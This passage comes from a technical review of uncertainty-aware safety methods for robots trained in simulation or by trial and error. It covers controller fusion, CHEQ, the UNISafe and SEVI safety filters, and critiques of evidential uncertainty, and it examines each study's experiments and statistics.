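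It also provides little evidence about safety. The reward penalized crashing or leaving the track, but there was no cost budget or safety filter, and Subhasish and colleagues do not report how often the robot crashed. Dyna-SAuR, the safety filter built on the same uncertainty estimate, aims to avoid failures during learning, but Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that it has no rigorous guarantee. A related method, UPSi, checks whether a planner can find a safe continuation before the robot acts. It includes a rigorous calculation of the states the robot could reach, but the training experiments used a simplified version.

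### What a simulator still offers

Failures in a simulator do no damage, which matters more for a heavy walking robot or a spacecraft than for a small robot on a track. The methods that offer guarantees also need data that would be hard to collect on hardware. Computing a gap function requires starting the system from every point on a grid, including states close to failure, and the checks by Ma and colleagues use thousands of runs or starting states.

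Even the Wheelbot needed a working controller to collect its first minute of data. A robot without one could collect its first real data with a policy trained in simulation, and a learned model could then take over. But the learned model would have no data on wet tile until the robot had stepped on it, whereas a simulator can at least include floors with very low friction before the robot leaves the lab.

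## Bayesian controller fusion: blending a learned policy with a conventional controller

Engineers can also leave a trained policy as it is and limit its influence on the robot when it is unsure. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this, called Bayesian controller fusion, in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*. At every time step, a learned policy and a conventional, hand-designed controller each propose an action, and the robot executes a blend that gives more weight to the more certain one. The policy should dominate in familiar situations, where it performs better, and the conventional controller everywhere else. A longer paper from the same group, *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021), adds simulated tests and examines the settings.

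### Two distributions and their product

Both proposals have to be normal distributions. For the policy, Rana and colleagues train an ensemble of ten policies in simulation. For each part of the action, such as forward speed, policy m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The fusion step uses the average of the means, μ_π, and the variance

$$\sigma_\pi^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_\pi)^2$$

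where M is the number of policies. The second term is ensemble disagreement. The first is the randomness that each policy keeps so that it goes on exploring during training, and it says nothing about lack of knowledge. Including it gives the conventional controller somewhat more weight everywhere.

The conventional controller always returns the same action for the same sensor reading. To give it a distribution, the program adds noise to the reading, runs the controller on many noisy copies, and takes the mean and variance of the actions. Such controllers barely react to small amounts of noise, so the variance can be close to zero, which would leave the policy with no influence. To prevent this, the engineer sets a minimum standard deviation by hand. In the longer paper, Rana and colleagues say that this minimum usually overrode the sampled value. The controller's uncertainty is therefore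 mostly constant and does not rise when the controller is about to make a mistake.

The program multiplies the two distributions and rescales the result, which is again a normal distribution:

$$w=\frac{\sigma_\psi^2}{\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_\psi^2},\qquad \mu=w\,\mu_\pi+(1-w)\,\mu_\psi,\qquad \sigma^2=w\,\sigma_\pi^2$$

Here ψ marks the conventional controller, and w is the policy's weight in the blend. The robot draws its action from this distribution.

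Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 1.0 and the controller proposes 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, its weight is 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, and the fused mean is

$$0.9\times1.0+0.1\times0.4=0.94$$

If the policy's standard deviation is 0.6, its weight drops to 20% and the fused mean is 0.52.

The policy's weight never reaches zero. *Multiplicative Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the method, used five policies and a minimum controller variance of 0.2. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, so the variance of the five proposed actions could not exceed 1, and the policy's weight never fell below about a sixth.

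### Tests in an office and on a robot arm

The first task was to drive a wheeled robot with a laser scanner to a goal without hitting anything. The conventional controller treats the goal as attracting the robot and obstacles as repelling it. Under this controller, the robot tends to oscillate between obstacles and can get stuck. The policies were trained in five simulated arenas. The real robot then drove two routes through a cluttered office, one with people walking about and one with narrow corridors unlike anything in the arenas.

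In the second task, an arm with seven joints had to reach a target while keeping its *manipulability* high, meaning it had to stay in postures from which it could easily move its hand in any direction. The conventional controller moves the hand straight to the target and ignores manipulability. The policies trained on targets in one part of the workspace, and the tests on the real arm used targets from all of it.

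The table combines results from both papers. The navigation score is 1 if the robot always reaches the goal by the shortest route and 0 if it never arrives.

| Test | Conventional controller | Policy alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation score, training arenas (simulated) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Navigation score, new environment (simulated) | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Time on office route 1 (real) | 274 s | collision | 135 s |
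| Time on office route 2 (real) | 277 s | collision | 117 s |
| Reaching success, new targets (simulated) | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Reaching success, all targets (real) | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |
| Average manipulability (real) | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.084 |

A tuned version of a standard navigation program took 263 and 258 seconds on the office routes, about twice as long as the fused controller.

Rana and colleagues give one time per route and don't mention repeats, so the navigation result may come from two drives. For the arm they describe ten targets, but one attempt at each can't produce a success rate of 98.2%. The smallest number of attempts per controller that fits both percentages is 56, with one failure for the fused controller and 12 for the policy alone. If those counts are right, the difference is too large to be due to chance, at least for those targets.

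The experiments are weaker evidence about the sim-to-real gap. Laser scans look much the same in simulation and reality, and the arm moved without touching anything. Even in simulation, the policy alone did worse in new surroundings and on new targets, so the main difficulty was probably unfamiliar situations rather than inaccurate physics in the simulator.

They also don't show that the uncertainty estimate was necessary. The comparison was between a single policy and an ensemble blended with a controller, and a fixed half-and-half blend might have avoided the same collisions. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, tested fixed blends in a simulated car race. Their method, CHEQ, trains an ensemble of networks to predict future reward and gives the policy less weight when those predictions disagree. They ran ten trained models on ten new tracks.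 Two versions of CHEQ finished 97% and 95% of the runs without leaving the track, while the other learned and blended methods, including the fixed blends, failed frequently.

This is better evidence that adapting the weight helps, although CHEQ also changed how the policy trains. In Bayesian controller fusion, the policy learns from the blended action as if it had chosen that action itself. Cramer and colleagues show how this can fail, using a pole balanced on a cart and a deliberately bad controller that always pushes left. A policy trained on blended actions learns that an upright pole needs no force. Blending that equally with the controller's action still pushes the cart left, so the pole falls. CHEQ trains the policy on its own action and gives it the current weight as an input, so it can learn to push right to counteract the controller.

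The more recent *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses an uncertainty estimate when learning a correction to a policy trained by imitation. In ten real trials of moving a can into a bin, the corrected policies performed nearly as well as in simulation, while the uncorrected ones did poorly. The trials did not include a correction learned without the uncertainty estimate, so they also leave open whether the estimate helped with transfer.

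### Blending compared with switching

An earlier paper from the same group, *Residual Reactive Navigation* (Rana, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), switches between actions instead of blending them. The policy outputs a correction, which the robot either adds to the conventional controller's action or ignores. The robot estimates the correction's variance using Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, and uses that variance as the probability of ignoring the correction. With a variance of 0.3, the robot follows the conventional controller alone in about 30% of steps, chosen at random.

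According to the 2021 paper, this method's abrupt switching made the control signal noisy, and blending gives smoother motion. This is plausible because a new random choice at every step can make the command jump back and forth. However, none of the papers compares switching and blending on the same robot and route. The times in the table come from the three studies, each with its own policies and runs.

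| Study | Method | Route 1: controller alone → combined | Route 2: controller alone → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Switching | 256 s → 211 s | 422 s → 223 s |
| 2020 | Blending | 271 s → 184 s | 148 s → 131 s |
| 2021 | Blending | 274 s → 135 s | 277 s → 117 s |

The 2021 version saved the most time, but the 2019 switching method saved a larger share on its second route than the 2020 blending method did on either. All three completed both routes without a collision, so these results give no evidence that blending is safer.

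The 2019 study compared switching with always applying the correction. On the real robot, the version without switching failed on the second route. In new simulated environments, the success rate was 93% with switching and 87% without. All the success rates in that test are multiples of one fifteenth, so the two versions probably differed by a single run.

### When the policy hands over

Blending relies on the conventional controller being safe wherever the policy is unsure. Rana and colleagues assume this, and they chose and tuned their controllers to make it so. In the longer paper they also tried a simpler controller that heads for the goal and ignores obstacles. It still helped the policy learn, but it was prone to collisions, and they consider it unsuitable for training on a real robot.

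A controller that works well alone may still fail when it takes over from a learned policy. In the car race, the conventional controller finished all 100 runs when it drove alone, while the two versions of CHEQ left the track in three and five runs. According to Cramer and colleagues, the uncertainty estimate worked in those runs and the controller took over, but it couldn't handle the situation. The likely reason is that CHEQ drove notably faster than the controller does alone. Testing a controller separately therefore doesn't establish that it is a safe fallback, because the policy may leave it in states it would never reach by itself.

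The policy's uncertainty also has to be high where the policy is wrong, and there is some evidence that it is. On the office route, the ensemble's uncertainty was higher at a spot where the policy alone had collided. On the arm, it was higher for three unfamiliar targets, all of which the policy alone failed to reach. But uncertainty was also high at the start of reaches to familiar targets, which Rana and colleagues attribute to the arm having several good ways to begin. Disagreement between policies measures how much their actions differ, which may not match how safe those actions are. CHEQ avoids this false alarm in principle, because its networks can all rate two different routes as equally good.

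In all these cases the sensors could register that something was new, such as a narrow corridor after an open arena. A physical difference may go undetected, because ten policies trained on the same simulated floor may respond identically to the first step on wet tile. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) offers some evidence that an ensemble can detect physical differences too. A safe default policy was run ten times on a real ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot whose motors have current and temperature limits. The predictions from an ensemble of reward-predicting networks differed widely on the data from those runs, which blocked the deployment of a new policy that walked stably in simulation. A policy that later met the criteria went on to 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo. The blocked deployment is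 consistent with the ensemble having detected a real mismatch, but it doesn't show that the policy would have failed.

### Averaging two safe actions

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead of the robot. The policy proposes turning left at 0.5 radians per second and the controller proposes turning right at the same rate, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For simplicity, assume the robot picks one turning rate and keeps it, and hits the obstacle if that rate is below 0.3 in either direction. Either proposal alone leads to a collision about 2% of the time. The fused distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the robot almost certainly drives into the obstacle.

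The formula fails here because it is meant for combining two independent measurements of a single quantity, such as two thermometer readings. In this case the two controllers propose different actions that would each work, but an action between them would not. The fused variance depends only on the variances of the two proposals, so it is equally small whether they agree or conflict.

Disagreement within the ensemble does not cause this problem. If half the policies turned left and half turned right, their average would also be straight ahead, but their variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.26. The conventional controller would then get 96% of the weight, and the robot would turn right.

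Averaging the two controllers' actions is harmless when every action between two safe ones is also safe, as is often true of speed. It is riskier for steering, and probably for walking. If one controller commands a leg to swing forward while the other commands it to take weight, the average may do neither properly.

Rana and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2020 and suggested using the conventional controller alone whenever it and the learned policy confidently disagree. A program could detect this by dividing the distance between the two proposals by their combined standard deviation. In the steering example the result is about 7, far larger than it would normally be for two measurements of the same quantity. But switching to one controller brings back the abrupt changes that blending was meant to remove.

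The problem may be rare in the experiments because the conventional controller guides the policy's exploration during training, so the two tend to pass obstacles on the same side. The robot also recomputes its action 100 times a second, and a slight asymmetry may steer it to one side before it reaches the obstacle.

### Training without a safety limit

The training has no safety constraint. In the navigation task, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the only penalty for a collision is losing the reward the policy might still have earned. Even so, Rana and colleagues report that the fused controller had no collisions during training in one simulated test with a fixed start and goal, while the other methods that learned with the help of a conventional controller all had several.

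The engineer can make the robot more cautious by lowering the conventional controller's minimum standard deviation, which gives that controller more weight. In the speed example with a policy deviation of 0.1, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the fused speed from 0.94 to 0.70. Unlike a cost budget, this setting doesn't directly limit how often the robot may collide. It also can't be very low during training. In the navigation task, the policy learned best with values between 0.5 and 1 and learned nothing with much lower values.

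The uncertainty estimate limits the policy only in unfamiliar states. If cutting close to a wall is the fastest way to the goal, all ten policies may learn to do it, and they will agree at a familiar corner. The fused action then follows them, even if the conventional controller would have kept a safer distance.

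## UNISafe and SEVI: overriding the policy when the safety prediction lacks support

Bayesian controller fusion measures only the policy's uncertainty about its action, so it cannot restrain a policy that confidently drives too close to a wall. A safety filter can do so by predicting the danger of each proposed action. That prediction may also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so two recent methods, UNISafe and SEVI, estimate how well the available data support it. When the predicted danger or the prediction's uncertainty is too high, they switch to a backup policy whose only purpose is to keep the system safe or return it to safety.

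*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe for robot arms that work from camera images. One of the tasks is to pull a block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. It's hard to write a simulator for this, so UNISafe learns a *world model* from recorded runs. The world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The relevant gap is therefore between the learned model and reality, rather than between a simulator and a robot.

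### Looking ahead in a learned model

A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. *Reachability analysis* then works out which states have no safe way forward, by giving each state a value V:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where z′ is the state the model predicts after action a. The value is the worst margin on the path ahead if the robot always takes the safest action. Suppose the current margin is 0.6, and the robot can either push the block, which leads to a value of −0.5, or tilt it, which leads to a value of 0.2. The current value is then 0.2. If tilting also led to a negative value, the current value would be negative while the tower was still standing, because no action could prevent the collapse.

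Reinforcement learning inside the world model is used to learn V and a backup policy that maximizes it. On the real robot, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action. The proposals can come from any policy or from a person with a hand controller.

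This search, like other planners, favours actions whose danger the model underestimates. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place, so the drive gets a safe value.

UNISafe prevents this by counting any transition with too much uncertainty as a failure. With u as the uncertainty of the transition that led to z, ε as a threshold and κ as a positive scale factor, the new margin is

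$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

The model's predictions are unreliable from an unfamiliar state onward, so the filter can't count a path through one as safe, even though the state may be harmless. Because the value accounts for future states, the filter also intervenes before the robot reaches a state in which every action is either dangerous or unfamiliar.

### Measuring and limiting the uncertainty

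The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each trained to predict a normal distribution for the next latent state. UNISafe measures their disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(x)^2\,dx$$

Here p with subscript k is the distribution predicted by network k, and H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The formula subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of all the predictions pooled together. The remainder is due to differences between the networks.

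In the earlier example, where five networks each predict a knee speed with a variance of 0.25, u is 0.008 on rubber and 1.13 on tile. If each variance on tile were 4 and the means were unchanged, u would be only 0.21, because the predictions would overlap heavily.

The ensemble evaluates the state and action together because a wrong prediction often looks like a familiar state. In a test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues compared the resulting filters by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states labelled safe and the share of unsafe states labelled unsafe. The filter with the ensemble scored 0.94, and the filter with a measure that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar scored 0.78.

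Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold ε using recorded runs that the networks did not train on. Jenga used 30 such runs. Each run's score is the 90th percentile of its uncertainty values, and ε is the 28th smallest score. In at least 90% of new runs like the recorded ones, uncertainty will then be below ε for at least 90% of the steps.

This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not establish how often the filter detects unfamiliar transitions. Random numbers in place of u would satisfy the same guarantee. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data, since they have no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether u is high where the model is wrong.

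### A car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

In another test, the simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 safe runs and 50 random ones, some of which ended in a collision. A filter that ignored uncertainty labelled 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe mislabelled 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the other filter. Over all starting positions, the two filters performed about equally, at 97% and 98%.

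The advantage depended on having little data about the danger. With 500 random runs instead of 50, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous also had a drawback in this experiment. The area beyond the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues switched off the uncertainty penalty there using the car's true position, which a real robot would not have.

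In a second simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Largest noise variance predicted by any network | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
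| Variance of the networks' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe's divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe overrode the policy about five times as often as the filter based only on labelled failures, so some of its benefit could come from intervening more often. The filter based on predicted noise is a fairer comparison because it intervened at almost the same rate as UNISafe. It failed in 25% of runs, compared with 20% for UNISafe. On these figures, about half of UNISafe's improvement over the labelled-failures filter came from better timing of its interventions. The predicted-noise filter achieved the other half, even though predicted noise is not designed to detect when a safety prediction lacks support.

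Seo and colleagues also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. In this harder version, the task policy failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with the known-failures filter and 22% with UNISafe. They also trained a policy whose reward included a penalty for ensemble disagreement, similar to the one SPiDR adds to the safety cost. In the standard version of the task, this policy failed in 63% of runs without a filter and 26% with UNISafe. However, it had no separate cost budget, so these results don't test SPiDR.

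UNISafe's hardware test used a world model trained on 720 real Jenga runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed were then replayed, passing through a filter before reaching the arm. The tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays with UNISafe and in 41 with the known-failures filter, which had been made more cautious for a fair comparison.

This is a large difference on a real robot, but replayed commands stay the same after the filter overrides them, while a person or a policy would react and might try something else. Every replayed run also needed an intervention, so the counts don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt good moves. Seo and colleagues showed that a human operator could still tilt and pull carefully, but they don't report a rate.

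UNISafe also halts the robot and asks for help if even the backup policy's action has an uncertainty above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different. An arm on a table can usually halt safely, but a trotting robot probably cannot.

### When the cameras cannot show the danger

A world model can only represent what the robot's sensors record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied two ways this limit can make a safety filter fail. In an *estimation gap*, the sensors don't show whether the robot is in danger now. In a *prediction gap*, they detect a failure once it happens but give no reliable warning.

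To create an estimation gap, they had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone. The filter tended to intervene, often too early, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate because the model had not learned that lifting it reduces the danger.

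Standard accuracy would have hidden much of this problem because most situations were safe. A simple classifier using ordinary images labelled 87% of situations correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. The researchers estimated that an ordinary image removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while an infrared image removed 80%.

The remedy was to train the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, so that the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at more variable temperatures than when it used both cameras. The extra training taught the model the effect of lifting the pan, but the temperature still wasn't visible in ordinary images.

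To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With only an ordinary camera, the model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor as well, it did so for one of the 50 recorded spills. Conformal prediction then set the spill probability at which the filter intervenes, with a target miss rate of 12%. With either version of the filter, the arm spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the version with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pouring movements and the camera-only version allowed 18%. Calibration thus made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with the touch sensor, but it blocked many more harmless movements.

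An ensemble would probably not help with the bottle. Half of the training runs used an empty bottle and half a full one, so the images are familiar, and well-trained networks should agree that either outcome is possible. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a robot that can't see or feel the rice, and UNISafe's measure excludes aleatoric uncertainty by design. Wet tile could cause the same problem if it appeared in the training data but the sensors could not distinguish it from dry tile.

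### Several filters, one backup at a time

Another approach is to train several complete filters and combine them. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* tested this in November 2025 on a simulated car overtaking on a highway. The study trained five value functions, each paired with its own backup policy, and varied only the random starting weights between pairs. For each pair, it used conformal prediction to estimate how far the learned value might exceed the safety that the backup policy achieved, and the filter subtracted that amount from the value.

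Without a filter, the car collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. The five individual filters reduced this to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%, and the ensemble reduced it to 4%. Combining the filters therefore protected against picking a bad one, but the ensemble failed in one more run than the best individual filter.

Unlike ensembles that measure disagreement, this one intervenes only if all five corrected values are unsafe, so one optimistic filter is enough to let an action through. When it intervenes, it uses the backup policy with the highest corrected value.

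The filter with a 22% failure rate also had the largest safety correction, so it took over earliest. The study suggests that this filter's backup policy behaved unpredictably because it had to act far from any danger, in states it had rarely encountered in training. More cautious settings did not consistently reduce failures for the other filters either, though 50 trials per setting is too few to identify a trend. As in the car race with CHEQ, an early or correct warning helps only if the backup policy can handle the situation.

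### SEVI's risk estimate

SEVI drops the world model and predicts the risk of each action directly. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use it to protect a robot while it learns a task by trial and error on the hardware. It relies on a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the risk of a future safety violation from a state and an action. The risk Q follows the recursion

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

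where c is 1 if a violation occurs at this step and 0 otherwise. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A violation now has a risk of 1, and a certain violation k steps ahead has a risk of 0.99 to the power k. The factor 1 − c ends the calculation at the first violation, so the risk stays between 0 and 1.

The critic doesn't output Q as a single number. It first clips the right-hand side of the recursion to between 1% and 99% and converts it to log-odds, log(Q/(1 − Q)). It then treats the result, y, as a noisy measurement with an unknown mean μ and an unknown noise variance σ². The network describes both unknowns with a *Normal-Inverse-Gamma* distribution:

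$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N\Big(m,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\Big),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

For each state and action, it outputs the four numbers m, ν, α and β. The best estimate of the mean is m, and converting it back from log-odds gives the predicted risk. The number ν acts like a count of the measurements behind that estimate. The other two describe the noise, which has an average variance of β/(α − 1). Since the average of ν measurements has a variance of σ²/ν, the uncertainty about the mean is

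$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

This is SEVI's measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, if α = 3 and β = 2, the average noise variance is 1, and the epistemic variance is 0.1 when ν is 10 and 1 when ν is 1.

Training makes the observed values of y likely under the predicted distribution. It also adds a penalty proportional to |y − m|(2ν + α) to discourage high evidence values for inaccurate predictions.

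### The gate and the backup policy

SEVI executes the task policy's action only if the predicted risk and the epistemic variance are both below their thresholds. Shithil and Liu train two critics and use the higher value for each quantity. For a USB insertion task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance. An action with m = −1 has a predicted risk of 0.27. In the example above, SEVI would execute it if ν were 10 but override it if ν were 1.

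Because of the discounting, a violation that is certain to happen raises the predicted risk above the threshold only when it is at most 42 steps away. The robot makes ten decisions a second in this task, so the risk gate covers about the next four seconds.

To set the thresholds, Shithil and Liu recorded 50 successful and 50 failed runs, tried many pairs of values, and picked the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. This method is simpler than conformal calibration and provides no coverage guarantee, but its data includes real failures, unlike UNISafe's calibration data. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the USB success rate by less than five percentage points, but Shithil and Liu don't report how it changed the number of unsafe events.

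SEVI trains its backup policy, which it calls a recovery policy, before task training begins. For the USB task, a person first demonstrated steering the arm away from near-failures 200 times. Training then rewards actions with low predicted risk while keeping the policy close to those demonstrations. The reward doesn't account for epistemic variance, and the gate doesn't check the backup policy's own actions. UNISafe would halt if its backup action were too uncertain, but SEVI as described would continue.

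### Nine hours of USB insertion

In the hardware experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a computer motherboard. Excessive contact force or entry into a forbidden region around other parts counted as an unsafe event. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy in 50 attempts. The table gives the average success rate and number of unsafe events per session, with standard deviations.

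| Method | Success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robot learning system (SERL), no filter | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 56 ± 7 |
| Penalty for violations in training, no filter | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 37 ± 6 |
| Filter with a point-estimate critic | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 32 ± 5 |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 15 ± 4 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same kind of critic and the same backup policy. Adding the uncertainty threshold cut unsafe events by 53% and raised the success rate. Three sessions is a small sample, but the difference of 17 events is several times the variation between sessions. The evidential critic alone made little difference, since the risk-only version had almost as many unsafe events as the point-estimate critic.

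SEVI trains its task policy on the robot rather than in simulation, so the experiment tests whether the gate prevents unsafe actions, not whether it makes a simulation-trained policy safer on hardware. The gate could in principle filter such a policy too, but SEVI's thresholds and backup policy came from real runs of the task, including 50 failures. Collecting such failures is feasible with a USB connector but expensive with a large walking robot.

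The improvement was similar for recovery from unwanted contact and recovery from getting stuck. It was smaller in both simulated tasks. The uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 in a block-pulling task, and from 360 to 310 in a task where the arm had to put a nut on a peg.

Uncertainty was not a good substitute for predicted risk, because a familiar action can still be dangerous. Over all three tasks, the gate that combined both had 31% fewer unsafe events than a gate that used uncertainty alone, and 23.5% fewer than one that used risk alone.

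Adding a second reason to intervene can only make the gate stricter for a given action, so the results do not show whether the combined gate's interventions were better informed or the gate was just more cautious. Shithil and Liu could have tested this by lowering the risk-only gate's threshold until it intervened as often as the combined gate, but they did not report such a test. They do report that interventions declined during one SEVI session as the task policy improved, so the robot was not simply relying on the backup policy for most of the task.

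### Predictions in changed surroundings

Shithil and Liu also tested the critics separately, after adding unfamiliar objects and moving the cables around the slot. SEVI predicted which runs would become unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of five critics and 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout. Its accuracy was higher partly because it had a low rate of false alarms. However, it detected only 57% of the unsafe runs, down from 82% in familiar surroundings.

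SEVI's expected calibration error in the changed surroundings was 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.13 for dropout. The ensemble was also badly calibrated in familiar surroundings, with an error of 0.38, so the change of scene doesn't explain its high error. Shithil and Liu do not explain how they converted the epistemic variance to the confidence that this measure requires. The result therefore doesn't show that a given variance, such as 0.45, has a consistent meaning.

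Speed is one reason to prefer an evidential critic, as it needs only one pass through the network. On the USB task, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2. Decisions were 100 milliseconds apart, so an ensemble would also have been fast enough to control the gate. The training sessions show that SEVI's uncertainty estimate was useful, but they didn't test whether an ensemble's would have worked as well.

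### Does evidential variance measure ignorance?

Several researchers doubt that evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the estimates are unreliable, partly because they do not vanish even with infinite data. They conclude that when these methods work well in practice, it is despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) find in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the training objective may not determine the uncertainty estimate uniquely, and that the estimated values are relative rather than absolute. Their analysis includes regression, the type of prediction SEVI makes.

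The formulas that SEVI uses show how this can happen. The predicted distribution of y depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, which equals 2 both when ν = 1 and β = 1 and when ν = 9 and β = 1.8. With α = 2 in both cases, the two sets of outputs fit any data equally well, but the epistemic variance is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so SEVI would override the first action and execute the second.

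The data alone therefore can't determine ν, which also depends on the penalty and the details of training. Wherever the prediction has any error, the penalty decreases as ν decreases. If training fully minimised the penalty while keeping the predicted distribution fixed, ν would approach zero and all of the variance would count as epistemic, however much data there was. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' complaint. Real training presumably stops well before that point.

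Evidential methods can also be overconfident. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, cites proofs that the distributions that minimize evidential losses put all their probability on a single point, which would mean no epistemic uncertainty. It accepts this criticism and treats the method as a heuristic, using early stopping and an extra loss term to keep the distribution from collapsing. *SEVI* doesn't discuss the criticism directly. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also finds that the training signal vanishes where a network assigns no evidence, so the network cannot learn from the examples that would help it most. If this affected a safety critic, an action could keep triggering the gate even after the robot had collected data on it.

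Shithil and Liu tested whether their uncertainty estimate responds to the amount of training data. They recorded 200 failures in which the connector got stuck between two video ports on the motherboard, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, three times for each amount. On 50 further failures in the same place, the epistemic variance fell consistently as the training data increased.

This is evidence that the estimate is not arbitrary, at least there and over that range of data. It doesn't answer the point about infinite data, because a value can fall between 20 and 200 runs and then level off above zero. Nor does it show that ν behaves like a count of measurements. A critic that has seen more examples usually predicts better, so its predicted distribution narrows, and the epistemic variance would shrink even if ν stayed the same. Reporting ν separately would have helped settle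 this.

SEVI's data-coverage test checks whether uncertainty falls as training data grows. It doesn't check whether uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions, which matters more there, because all the test runs came from the same place as the training runs. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) measured epistemic uncertainty in another way and found both effects, with uncertainty rising considerably on test images far from the training data. The experiment with moved cables and new objects is more relevant to unfamiliar conditions, but it measured how well the critic predicted failures rather than whether uncertainty rose, and the critic missed 43% of the failures.

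A gate can work with a purely relative uncertainty estimate, as long as unsupported actions tend to get higher values than well-supported ones and the threshold is set under the robot's operating conditions. SEVI met the second condition in the USB training sessions because its calibration runs came from the same robot and task. A threshold chosen in a simulator would be harder to trust because it could separate safe actions from unsafe ones there but not on the hardware.

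## Sim-to-Lab-to-Real and SafeAPT: an intermediate stage before full deployment

A safety threshold chosen in a simulator deserves more trust once it has worked in conditions closer to the real ones. Developers of self-driving cars use test tracks for this reason. Two methods from 2022 include such a stage in training. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real refines its policies in more realistic environments and calculates a lower bound on their success rate in new ones. SafeAPT runs a series of trials on the real robot, each restricted to policies that its model predicts are safe.

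### Two policies that learn side by side

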